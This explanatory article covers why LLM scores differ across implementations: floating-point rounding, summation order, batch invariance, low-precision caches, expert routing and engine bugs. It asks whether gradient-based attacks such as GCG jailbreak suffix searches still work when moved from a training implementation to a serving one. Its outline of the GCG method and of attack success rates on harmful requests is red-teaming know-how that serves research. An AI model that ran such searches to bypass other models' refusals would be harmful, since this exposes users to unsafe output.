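# Numerical reproducibility of model outputs across implementations, and its effect on gradient-based attacks

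## Floating-point scores and gradient-based attacks

A trained machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce scores. The procedure leaves many details unspecified, such as the order in which to add up a long sum or how many digits to keep in intermediate results, and different programs handle these details differently. An *implementation* of the model is the code, libraries, number formats and hardware that compute scores from the weights and an input. Numerical reproducibility is how closely the scores agree when the weights and the input stay the same and only the run or the implementation changes.

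Developers of large language models often use a training implementation, which computes gradients and updates the weights, alongside a serving implementation, or inference engine, which runs a finished model fast. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a common pairing, with the library Hugging Face Transformers for training and the engine vLLM for generating text. Even with identical weights and the same nominal number format, the two can give the same word different probabilities.

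Most users would never notice small floating-point differences between implementations. These differences could matter more for an input that someone has found by searching for one that pushes a score past a threshold. A gradient-based attack optimises an input in this way, using the derivative of a loss with respect to the input. Because the search needs gradients, it normally runs in a training implementation, while the model people use may well run in a serving implementation.

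### From an input to a decision

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that consist largely of matrix multiplications (in other words, of very many long sums of products), and ends with one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

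p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a map from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities.

The program then picks a token, either by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0. It appends the token to the input and repeats the calculation. Random drawing gives different texts on different runs even if every score is identical to the last bit, so anyone studying numerical differences has to compare the scores directly or use greedy decoding.

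Under greedy decoding, the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so ln(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b, and the margin can be calculated from the printed probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two greedy answers to the same question agree up to a certain token and then diverge. At that token, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In logits, "know" led by about 0.125 in the first answer and trailed by about 0.0002 in the second, so the two runs chose different words and computed every later token from different text.

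A classifier, such as a filter that flags harmful messages, computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The margin is the distance between the two, so a score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 has a margin of 0.03. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022), a paper on how rounding can undermine mathematical guarantees about classifiers, uses the linear case, where the score is w·x + b and the threshold is zero. Dividing the absolute value of that score by the length of w gives the distance from the input x to the decision boundary. With several classes, the decision between two of them changes where the difference between their scores passes through zero. Greedy decoding works the same way, with one class per token in the vocabulary.

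Where the score is a steep function of the input, a tiny change to the input can eliminate a large margin in the score, and attacks exploit this steepness. A change of implementation changes the score directly, without changing the input. If it changes every logit by at most ε, the gap between two logits changes by at most 2ε, so a token that leads by more than 2ε stays ahead.

### Number formats and rounding

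Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, each made up of a sign, an exponent and a significand, much as scientific notation writes 3450 as 3.45 × 10³. The significand has a limited number of digits, so results often have to be rounded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues, illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250. Larger numbers are also spaced further apart. In this format, the steps are 0.01 just above 1 and 10 just above 1000.

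Real formats work in binary. Rounding a number x to the nearest value with p significant bits gives x(1 + δ), where δ is at most 2⁻ᵖ in size, as long as x lies within the format's normal range. This bound on the relative error is the unit roundoff. Scott and Tůma (2024), in *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic*, list the values for the formats that matter here:

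| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ |

(Yuan and colleagues count 23, 10 and 7 bits for the same formats, because the leading 1 of the significand is not stored.) BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 and therefore nearly the same range, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas FP16 stops at about 65,500. But BF16 is less precise than FP32, with about three decimal digits compared with eight, according to the explainer *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020). Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores almost exactly but both 16-bit formats round to 1.

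Their two answers may have diverged because of a small numerical difference. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a one-step change in a single logit of that size would account for the whole change from a 0.125 lead for "know" to a virtual tie.

Implementations seem to round a single number to BF16 in the same way, but their results start to differ when they compute sums. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test values for each, reports no notable divergence among the Google, Intel, ARM and NVIDIA versions of BF16 in 21 boundary cases. All of them round to the nearest value, and in a tie they take the neighbour whose last bit is zero.

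Take 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16. Eight significant bits can represent every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones. Adding from the left, 256 + 1 should give 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258. The tie rule picks 256. Adding the second 1 repeats the same step with the same result, so

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256.

Adding the two ones first gives 2, which is exact, and 258 is a BF16 number, so

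256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result. Rounding errors can also accumulate. If a program started with 256 in BF16 and added 1 a thousand times, rounding after each addition, it would still have 256, even though BF16 can represent the correct total of 1,256 exactly.

Practical code usually sums more accurately than this. In *Summation bfloat16*, a thread on the developer forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user asks why the built-in sum of BF16 numbers is more accurate than a handwritten one, and the answer is that the built-in routine keeps its running total in FP32. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. FP32 fails in the same way at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, where adding 1 twice changes nothing but adding 2 works. Among the short sums that Yuan and colleagues tabulate,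 the result of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 depends on the order of addition in BF16 but not in FP32, while the result of 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 depends on it in both. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers with a true sum of zero 10,000 times, added them in 64-bit arithmetic each time, and got 102 different totals.

Each of these totals is the correct result of its own sequence of roundings. Two bug-free programs can therefore disagree if they add numbers in different orders or round an intermediate value to 16 bits at different points.

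### Three kinds of sameness

People use "deterministic" and "reproducible" for several properties, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Run-to-run determinism means that a program given the same inputs twice returns the same bits twice. Graphics processors (GPUs) can violate it because they split a sum over many cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation in language-model output in a similar way, saying that thread scheduling sets the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and rejects it. It reports multiplying the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU with identical results, and argues that the forward pass of a typical language model (the calculation from input to logits) contains no operations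 whose order is left to chance. The repeated multiplication tests only one operation at one size, so the broader claim depends on the argument about how programmers write these routines.

A computation is batch-invariant if an input's result does not depend on how many other inputs are processed with it. Servers group requests from many users into batches, and the fastest way to split up a sum depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab computed the first row of a matrix product once by itself and once along with 2,047 other rows. The two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669, even though each calculation gives the same result every time it is repeated. The example is contrived, since the terms in the sums run to about a million and largely cancel. A user cannot see or control what else is in the batch, so sending the same request twice can give results that seem to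 differ at random.

The post also reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered one question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that keep the same reduction order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that the differences came from reduction order changing with batch size, because randomly ordered additions would have continued to produce different answers.

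Two implementations can each be run-to-run deterministic and batch-invariant and still differ from one another, by exactly the same amount every time, because each has its own order of operations and its own rounding. But as Thinking Machines Lab points out, a training implementation cannot match a serving implementation bit for bit if the serving implementation gives different results for two identical requests. Bitwise agreement is a strict standard, and the more usual one is agreement within a tolerance.

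Established terms do not always separate these properties. *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen) defines reproducibility as bitwise identical results from several runs of the same program, possibly on different hardware. This is stricter than run-to-run determinism, but it covers only one program, so vLLM and Transformers could each meet it and still produce different results. Experiments can also mix the properties. Yuan and colleagues compared all twelve combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, so the overall spread they measured reflects a failure of batch invariance as well as hardware differences.

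### How a gradient-based attack works on images

Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input and changes the input to raise the loss.

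The change has to stay small, or it would amount to swapping one picture for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin by fixing a set S of allowed perturbations. For images they let every pixel value move by at most some ε. The simplest attack takes a single step to the edge of that range, with each pixel moving in whichever direction raises the loss:

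x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each one, returns to the allowed range. Starting from the original image x, or from a random point near it, it repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection, the move to the nearest point in the allowed set. For a limit on each pixel this is mere clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53.

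This version uses only the sign of the gradient to compute the step. A rounding error in the gradient therefore affects a pixel only if it flips the gradient's sign there, which is likely only where the gradient was already close to zero.

The search also seems to have many good end points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, although the end points were far apart. If rounding sends a search down a different path, it will therefore probably still find an image that is about as damaging. These results come from small image classifiers, and they do not show whether an image found with one implementation keeps its effect in another.

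### How it works on text

An attacker can change a pixel value by 0.01 but can only keep a token or replace it with another, and there are far too many possible replacements to try them all. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. The attacker chooses a target continuation and defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In each round, the method uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change with each possible replacement at each position the attacker controls. This estimate is linear and takes little compute. The method shortlists the replacements that look best, draws a random sample from the shortlist, computes the actual loss for every candidate in the sample, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

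The gradient can therefore be quite rough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a prediction from the model's forward pass, but still makes the final selection by actual loss. In GCG, that selection would be more sensitive to rounding than the gradient, since two candidates whose losses differ by less than the numerical error may swap ranks. The search then continues from a different text.

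The total loss also puts a lower bound on each target token's lead over its rivals. If the total loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the target continuation has a probability above one half. Every token in it must then also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will produce the full target. At a total loss of 0.1, the continuation has a probability of about 0.905, and each token leads its nearest rival by at least ln(0.905 / 0.095), or roughly 2.25 in logits. That is eighteen times the BF16 step of 0.125. If the search stops at a much higher loss, there is no such guarantee, and a single token with a small lead may determine whether the model produces the target.

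Attackers and researchers usually look beyond the target phrase and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the optimised input causes the chosen error under a stated test. The rate depends heavily on the test. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on one set of harmful requests. The success rate was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the content of the answers. Under the stricter GPT-4o test, the rate fell to 39.9% for a model with one billion parameters and 4.0% for one with 20 billion. The three models come from different families, and the researchers kept the search short to save computation, so size may not fully explain the fall. Since changing the judge alone moved the rate by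 about thirty points, a comparison of two implementations must use the same judge for both before it can attribute a difference in success rate to arithmetic.

### An input scored by a second implementation

Suppose a search in implementation A finds an input whose score is past the decision boundary by a margin m, and implementation B's score for the same input differs by d, where a negative d is a shift back towards the boundary. The input still works in B if m + d > 0. For generated text, this condition must hold separately at each token that matters. Random noise added deliberately by a defender would be another term in the sum.

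Whether an input tuned on one implementation still succeeds on another depends on the values of the margin m and the disagreement d. A search that stops at the first success may leave m close to zero, so almost any disagreement could undo the success. One that continues until the loss levels off may leave a margin many times larger than any rounding error. The size of d depends on which details the two implementations handle differently and on how much those differences grow through the layers.

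## Why the same weights give different scores

Two implementations can give different scores for the same input because they compute the same mathematical function but round differently. This is a *rounding difference*. They can also have a *function difference*, where a bug or a setting makes one of them compute a different function. More precise number formats reduce rounding differences but not function differences, which can be of any size.

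*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how often each occurs. It examines reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, another popular inference engine. In a silent error, the engine runs without an error message but its output is wrong, inconsistent or worse than it should be. Across the 70 reports that developers had closed, 19.4% of the causes were purely numerical. The others were faults in the general machinery of the engine (30.6%), in the code for a particular model (25.5%), or in kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a GPU (24.5%). People file reports when they notice something wrong, so this sample probably understates how common rounding differences are. But it suggests that a visible drop in quality usually has some other cause.

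### Rounding location

Two consecutive operations can run as separate kernels or as one fused kernel. With separate kernels, the first writes its result to memory, often in BF16, and the second reads it back. A fused kernel can keep the result in FP32 and use it directly, which also saves time because moving numbers to and from memory is slow. Ke and colleagues write this with R for rounding to BF16 and f and g for the two operations. Separate kernels compute

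R(g(R(f(x)))),

and a fused kernel computes

R(g(f(x))).

Separate kernels for f and g round f(x) to BF16 before g uses it, while a fused kernel rounds only the final result. Suppose f(x) is 1.00390625 and g multiplies by 3. The value 1.00390625 lies halfway between two BF16 numbers and rounds to 1, so the separate kernels return 3. The fused kernel computes 3.01171875 and rounds it to 3.015625, the next BF16 number above 3.

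Ke and colleagues found three places in the Qwen family of open-weight models where fusion changes when results are rounded. The first is the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating the vectors that the attention layers compare. The second is SwiGLU, which passes one list of numbers through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by another list. The third is the addition of a layer's output to its input, followed by RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers by its root mean square. Here a fused kernel normalises the unrounded sum, whereas separate kernels normalise the rounded one.

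To measure the effect, they let vLLM generate answers and computed the log-probability of every generated token in both vLLM and Transformers. The average of vLLM's value minus the Transformers value estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For three models, this average was between 0.00038 and 0.00074 per token. Positive and negative differences partly cancel in it, so the difference for a typical token is larger. When differences are small, the KL divergence is about half their mean square, which would put the typical difference at roughly 0.03 to 0.04. (This last step is arithmetic and does not come from the paper.)

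Keeping intermediate values in FP32 in all three places on the Transformers side, as fused kernels do, reduced the KL estimate by 9% to 26%, so most of the gap came from other causes. Making this change in SwiGLU alone widened the gap in two of the three models, for example from 0.00038 to 0.00042 in Qwen3-8B-Base. This may be because errors in different places had partly cancelled before the change. More precision in one implementation does not always bring it closer to another, though in these experiments even partial alignment was enough to keep training stable.

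Compilers can also change where rounding happens. Many processors can compute a × b + c either as a single operation that rounds once or as a separate multiplication and addition that round twice, and the compiler may choose between them. *BMOA* (2026), a method for diagnosing such effects, compared the results of small numerical programs under different compiler settings with a high-precision decimal reference. Of 63 combinations of program and setting, 20 gave a different result from the baseline. Sixteen of the 20 were closer to the reference than the baseline was and four were further away, so an implementation that gives an unexpected result may be the more accurate one. The test deliberately used sensitive inputs, so these counts are weak evidence of how often compilers matter in practice.

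### Reduction order

Implementations also divide the work among kernels differently. Ke and colleagues note that vLLM merges some matrix products that Transformers may run separately, such as those for attention's queries, keys and values. Merging should not change the result mathematically, but a matrix with a different shape may get a different kernel, which may add in a different order.

Thinking Machines Lab explains why fast kernels change how the terms of a sum are grouped. In the simplest method, a single GPU core computes each of the long sums in a matrix product, and each core normally handles a whole rectangular tile of results. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, in tiles of 128 by 128, has 64 tiles, which is too few to keep the GPU busy. The kernel can then use more cores by splitting the sums, a technique called split-K, but this groups the terms differently. For example, two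 cores might each add half the terms of a sum, after which the kernel adds the two partial results.

Batch size matters because it sets the number of rows in the result. With a small batch, it may be fastest to split the sums or to switch to hardware instructions for smaller tiles, and each instruction may add numbers in its own order. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually do not use the GPU's specialised matrix units.

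Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens in a text, so the length of the text matters too. Engines store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32 and a text has 128 tokens, 80 of which are in the cache. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. The scores can therefore depend on whether the engine has already processed the beginning of the text.

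For a long cache, the engine may also divide the sum among cores. With 1,000 cached tokens and four free cores, each core would get 250 tokens, but a busier server might split the sum into only two pieces of 500. Batch-invariant kernels keep the split the same regardless of load by fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number.

Large models run on several GPUs. In a common arrangement, each GPU holds part of a weight matrix and computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results. A sum of 4,096 terms is split into two sums of 2,048 on two GPUs or four sums of 1,024 on four, so moving a model to a larger server can change its scores.

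Just before inference, some software runs short speed tests to choose the fastest kernel for the hardware and the shape of the input. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues traced deviations in the outputs of neural networks to this auto-tuning in 2023. Different kernels combine partial results in different orders, and a program could choose another kernel after a restart, even on the same machine. The repeated matrix multiplication at Thinking Machines Lab would not have revealed this, since it would normally use the same kernel every time.

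More recent measurements cover whole inference systems. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) begins with a calculation that amounts to adding 10,000 products, each equal to 0.0001, so the exact total is 1. In FP32, an NVIDIA A100 GPU gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 gave about 0.99999905. FP32 numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the A100's result was one step too low and the H100's was sixteen steps too low.

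They then ran three language models on 30 combinations of engine, attention kernel and GPU type. At temperature 0, the differences were so consistent that a classifier could identify all three components without error from the answers to a set of prompts. So rounding differences between implementations are largely systematic.

The differences can also be large for a single token. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave "yes" a probability of 37.75% in one system, 49.99% in a second and 56.22% in a third. The logit for "yes" was 0.50 below the logit for "no" in the first system, equal to it in the second and 0.25 above it in the third. These round numbers suggest that the systems stored the final logits in BF16, where the steps between 16 and 64 are 0.125 or 0.25. Moving each logit by one step of 0.25 would change the gap between them by at most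 0.5, but the gap varied by 0.75, so some of the difference must have built up in earlier layers. However, Wimbauer and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the model was nearly undecided on it. The systems also differed in more than one component, so the example does not show which one was responsible.

### Low-precision caches and weights

Inference engines can save memory by storing the KV cache with fewer bits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three main ways these engines differ from training frameworks, along with the order of summation in attention and the fusion of operations. The common 8-bit format E4M3 has four significant bits, so its relative rounding error can reach 6.25%, sixteen times the maximum in BF16.

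Their paper also contains a useful bound on how errors in logits affect the probability of a token. If no logit changes by more than a small ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about

2ε(1 − p).

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising the token's logit by ε raises its log-probability by about ε(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, because the sum grows too. Lowering all the other logits by ε raises it by about the same amount again. With ε = 0.01, the two effects together can change the log-probability by about 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 99% and by about 0.02 for one with a probability of 1%. So in an attack that tries to make a target continuation likely, rounding can change the loss most at the start of the search, when the target is still improbable,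 and least once the search has succeeded.

Some engines also store the weights in 8 bits. The two implementations then have slightly different weights, so the mismatch could count as either a rounding difference or a function difference. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the mismatch caused by the engine's arithmetic from that caused by outdated weights. The arithmetic part stayed roughly constant as training changed the weights, which suggests that it depends mainly on the engine.

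Coarse rounding need not cause disagreement if both implementations round the same way. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that training in BF16 and generating text in the 8-bit format FP8 caused larger discrepancies in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both largely removed the discrepancy due to quantisation, although it made training less precise.

### Expert routing

Each expert layer in a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. If the experts ranked k and k+1 have scores of 2.001 and 2.000, an error of 0.001 in each score can reverse their order. The layer then uses a different expert, whose output may be very different.

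Routing output jumps wherever one expert replaces another, whereas in most other operations a small change in the input leads to a limited change in the output. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, small numerical differences can change which experts are selected, independently in every layer and for every token. A change in an early layer also alters the inputs of all later routers, so it can cause further changes in selection.

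Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, measured the effect of a single fusion on Kimi K2.5. It used a variant of the KL divergence to compare each configuration with a reference that had all fusions switched off. A configuration with the same settings as the reference scored 0.000070, which the company treats as the noise floor. Fusing one group of operations in the implementation's 58 expert layers raised this to 0.000193. Both values are well below the company's limit of 0.001. The test covered only 25 prompts, which the company chose, and it doesn't show how much of the increase came from tokens being routed to different experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies inconsistent routers as the main source of the mismatch between training and inference in mixture-of-experts models.

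Two implementations can give equal scores while using different experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) constructs a case in which two experts have equal routing weights and give identical outputs for the current input. Swapping one for the other leaves every token probability unchanged, but training would then adjust different weights. The gradient with respect to the input can probably differ too, because two experts that give the same output for one input can still respond differently to a small change in it. A search for an adversarial input might therefore take different directions in two implementations whose scores match.

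### Different functions

Function differences can begin before the model does any arithmetic. There is usually more than one way to divide a text into tokens, and the model's scores depend on the division. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine may convert its generated tokens into text, which the training implementation then tokenises again. Li, Zhou and Lan point out that this can produce a different token sequence. *T1* (2026), a training system for AI agents that work in a terminal, avoids this by passing on the original token numbers. An attacker who searches over tokens but must submit text faces the same problem.

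Chat models also need a template, which marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. A template may add a default system prompt, and even an extra line break changes the tokens. Many models expect a special token at the beginning of the text. Two implementations that differ in any of these details evaluate different inputs, even when the user types the same words.

Batching can also cause mistakes. If the texts in a batch have different lengths, a program may add padding tokens to the shorter ones. It must then mask the padding so that attention ignores it, and keep it from shifting the position numbers of the real tokens. RoPE's settings determine how fast the rotation angle grows with position and how to adapt it to long texts. If these settings are wrong, the angles don't match those in training, and the error may become obvious only in long texts.

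Finally, engines often rearrange the weights when they load a model, for example by merging several matrices or dividing one among GPUs. A mistake here can leave part of a matrix missing or in the wrong place. Gu and colleagues document several function differences of these kinds:

| Fault | Model and engine | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| No beginning-of-text token | Gemma 3 in vLLM | Lower accuracy on school maths problems |
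| Short attention window in every layer | Gemma 3 in vLLM | Lower accuracy than in Transformers |
| Attention mask not updated | DeepSeek OCR 2 in SGLang | Results differ from Transformers |
| Output layer loaded incorrectly | Qwen3-VL in SGLang | Incorrect results |
| Final scoring layer split incorrectly among GPUs | Qwen 3 Reranker in vLLM | Lower accuracy on several GPUs |

A model run with the wrong attention window can still produce plausible output. Gemma 3 is meant to restrict attention to nearby tokens in only some of its layers, but vLLM did so in all of them. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing the problem. On one arithmetic question about a sandwich order, Transformers gave the correct total of $29 and vLLM gave $100, both with fluent step-by-step explanations.

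Sometimes two engines compute the same log-probabilities but report different ones. An engine may report them as the model computed them, or after applying the temperature and removing unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability, then scales their probabilities up to sum to one. If the remaining tokens had a total probability of 0.9, each of their log-probabilities rises by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, which is larger than the typical rounding difference in the experiments of Ke and colleagues.

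Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's commercial service, which runs Claude models on three types of hardware. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.

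Another fault came from rounding. The models computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to FP32 because this was faster. Operations that should have identified the same most probable token then ran at different precisions, and the program sometimes dropped that token. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds a maximum probability of 0.4123 in FP32 and another keeps only tokens that reach this value. If the second operation runs in BF16, it has 0.4121 for the same token and discards it. A rounding error of 0.0002 thus makes the program choose from the wrong set of tokens.

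Anthropic introduced a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to FP32.

### A worked example from the vLLM forum

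In the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user posted log-probabilities for one short text from vLLM and Hugging Face (HF) Transformers. The code runs a small model, OPT-125m, in FP16 in both implementations. It also starts the Transformers input with the special token that vLLM normally adds, which rules out one common reason for the two to compute different functions. The 28 pairs of values differ by up to 0.0065.

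All 28 Transformers values are FP16 numbers, to the precision printed, because the code calculates them from FP16 logits and keeps the result in FP16. The vLLM values lie between FP16 numbers, so vLLM must have used a more precise format for the last step. From this we can work out how much of each gap the final rounding could explain. The last two columns of the following table are calculated here, not taken from the post.

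| vLLM | Transformers | Difference | FP16 step at this size | Largest final rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13.970478 | −13.968750 | 0.0017 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| −5.587636 | −5.585938 | 0.0017 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| −1.737985 | −1.731445 | 0.0065 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| −0.478345 | −0.476074 | 0.0023 | 0.00024 | 0.00012 |

Rounding −13.970478 to FP16 gives exactly the Transformers value, −13.968750. But −0.478345 rounds to −0.478271, which is nine FP16 steps from the Transformers value. By the same calculation, final rounding is enough to explain 17 of the 28 gaps but not the other 11.

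In those 11 cases, at least part of the gap must have arisen earlier in the calculation. According to one reply in the thread, the two implementations use different kernels. The code also requests all the vLLM scores for the text in one call, but for Transformers it adds one token at a time and reruns the model on the longer text. The matrices therefore have different shapes, which may lead to different reduction orders.

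The user then repeated the comparison in FP32 and found the differences "almost negligible", as one would expect if rounding caused them, but did not post the new numbers.

### Rerunning in higher precision

The same test can help diagnose other disagreements. BF16 and FP16 numbers convert to FP32 exactly, so the weights stay the same while the arithmetic becomes more precise. Moving to FP32 reduces the largest relative rounding error by a factor of 8,192 from FP16 and 65,536 from BF16. If the gap of 0.0065 in the forum example came entirely from rounding, it should shrink to roughly 0.000001, whereas the effect of a missing token or a wrong attention mask would stay about the same. If the FP32 result is unclear, the test can be repeated in FP64, which reduces rounding errors by a further factor of about 500 million.

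The comparison should use the scores of a fixed sequence of tokens, because generated text can be misleading. In another thread, *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, a user ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in FP32 in both Transformers and vLLM and still got different greedy answers to "How are you?". A reply, apparently from an automated assistant, attributes the difference to kernels, batching and numerical precision. But the vLLM code turns off the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, whereas the Transformers code uses the model's default settings. If these include a penalty, the two programs selected tokens using different scores. The post doesn't give enough information to decide between the two explanations.

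A gap that disappears in FP32 doesn't prove a rounding difference either, because changing the format can also change the kernel. The user in the first thread found FP32 slow, and another participant suspected that vLLM had stopped using FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel. A bug in such a kernel would then disappear along with the rounding errors. The compiler fault at Anthropic was even harder to track down, because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. A program set to FP32 also may not use full FP32 precision throughout. For example, NVIDIA's TF32 mode rounds the inputs of matrix products to 11 significant bits.

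In mixture-of-experts models, higher precision makes it less likely that two experts swap places, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a swap that still occurs. The average gap in scores may therefore fall sharply while a few tokens continue to differ by a lot. Comparing the selected experts as well as the scores would reveal these swaps.

Gu and colleagues test a suspect implementation without changing its normal number format. They run a trusted reference, such as Transformers, once in low precision and once in FP32. For each part of the model, they measure how far the suspect implementation's result and the reference's low-precision result are from the FP32 result, then divide the first distance by the second. If only rounding is involved, the ratio should be close to 1. In parts without a bug, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, depending on the setting, and 99% of the ratios were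 below 1.41. In parts with a known bug, the ratios ranged from 3.13 to 1,093.75.

This separation is wide, but the bugs in the benchmark were all serious enough for someone to report, so subtler ones might fall below Gu and colleagues' threshold of 1.5. The method also depends on a correct reference.

One bug in their benchmark shows why a rounding difference may still need fixing. For the text-embedding model e5-mistral-7b-instruct, vLLM's results didn't match those from Transformers because vLLM kept a running total in BF16. Rerunning the model in FP32 should remove the discrepancy, which would identify it as a rounding difference. The developers still had good reason to treat it as a defect, because a more precise running total would have avoided most of the error.

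## The case for exact agreement

Engineers usually accept a numerical difference between two implementations if it stays within a tolerance. Thinking Machines Lab objects to this habit in a post that criticises people who loosen the tolerance of a failing test, or who assume that a gap in log-probabilities between two implementations can't be a real bug. The differences are tiny in a single calculation, but a language model repeats the calculation for every token, and one changed token alters the input to all later ones.

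### Small differences in long answers

The lab's experiment generated 1,000 greedy answers, each 1,000 tokens long, to a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. There were 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The disagreement over Feynman's birthplace at token 103 explains little of this variety, because only eight answers said "New York City". The other 992 answers still agreed at that point, and they produced at least 72 of the 80 versions.

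*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such splits occur when a model moves to a different type of GPU. They collected the margin between the top two logits at 2.6 million generated tokens. Most margins were large, but about 1% were below 0.1. For x below 0.1, the share of margins smaller than x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model.

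A change of GPU flips a token if it shifts the margin by more than the margin's size and in the right direction. For a shift of size Δ, the probability of a flip at one token is therefore about

p = ½ρΔ,

and the probability that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

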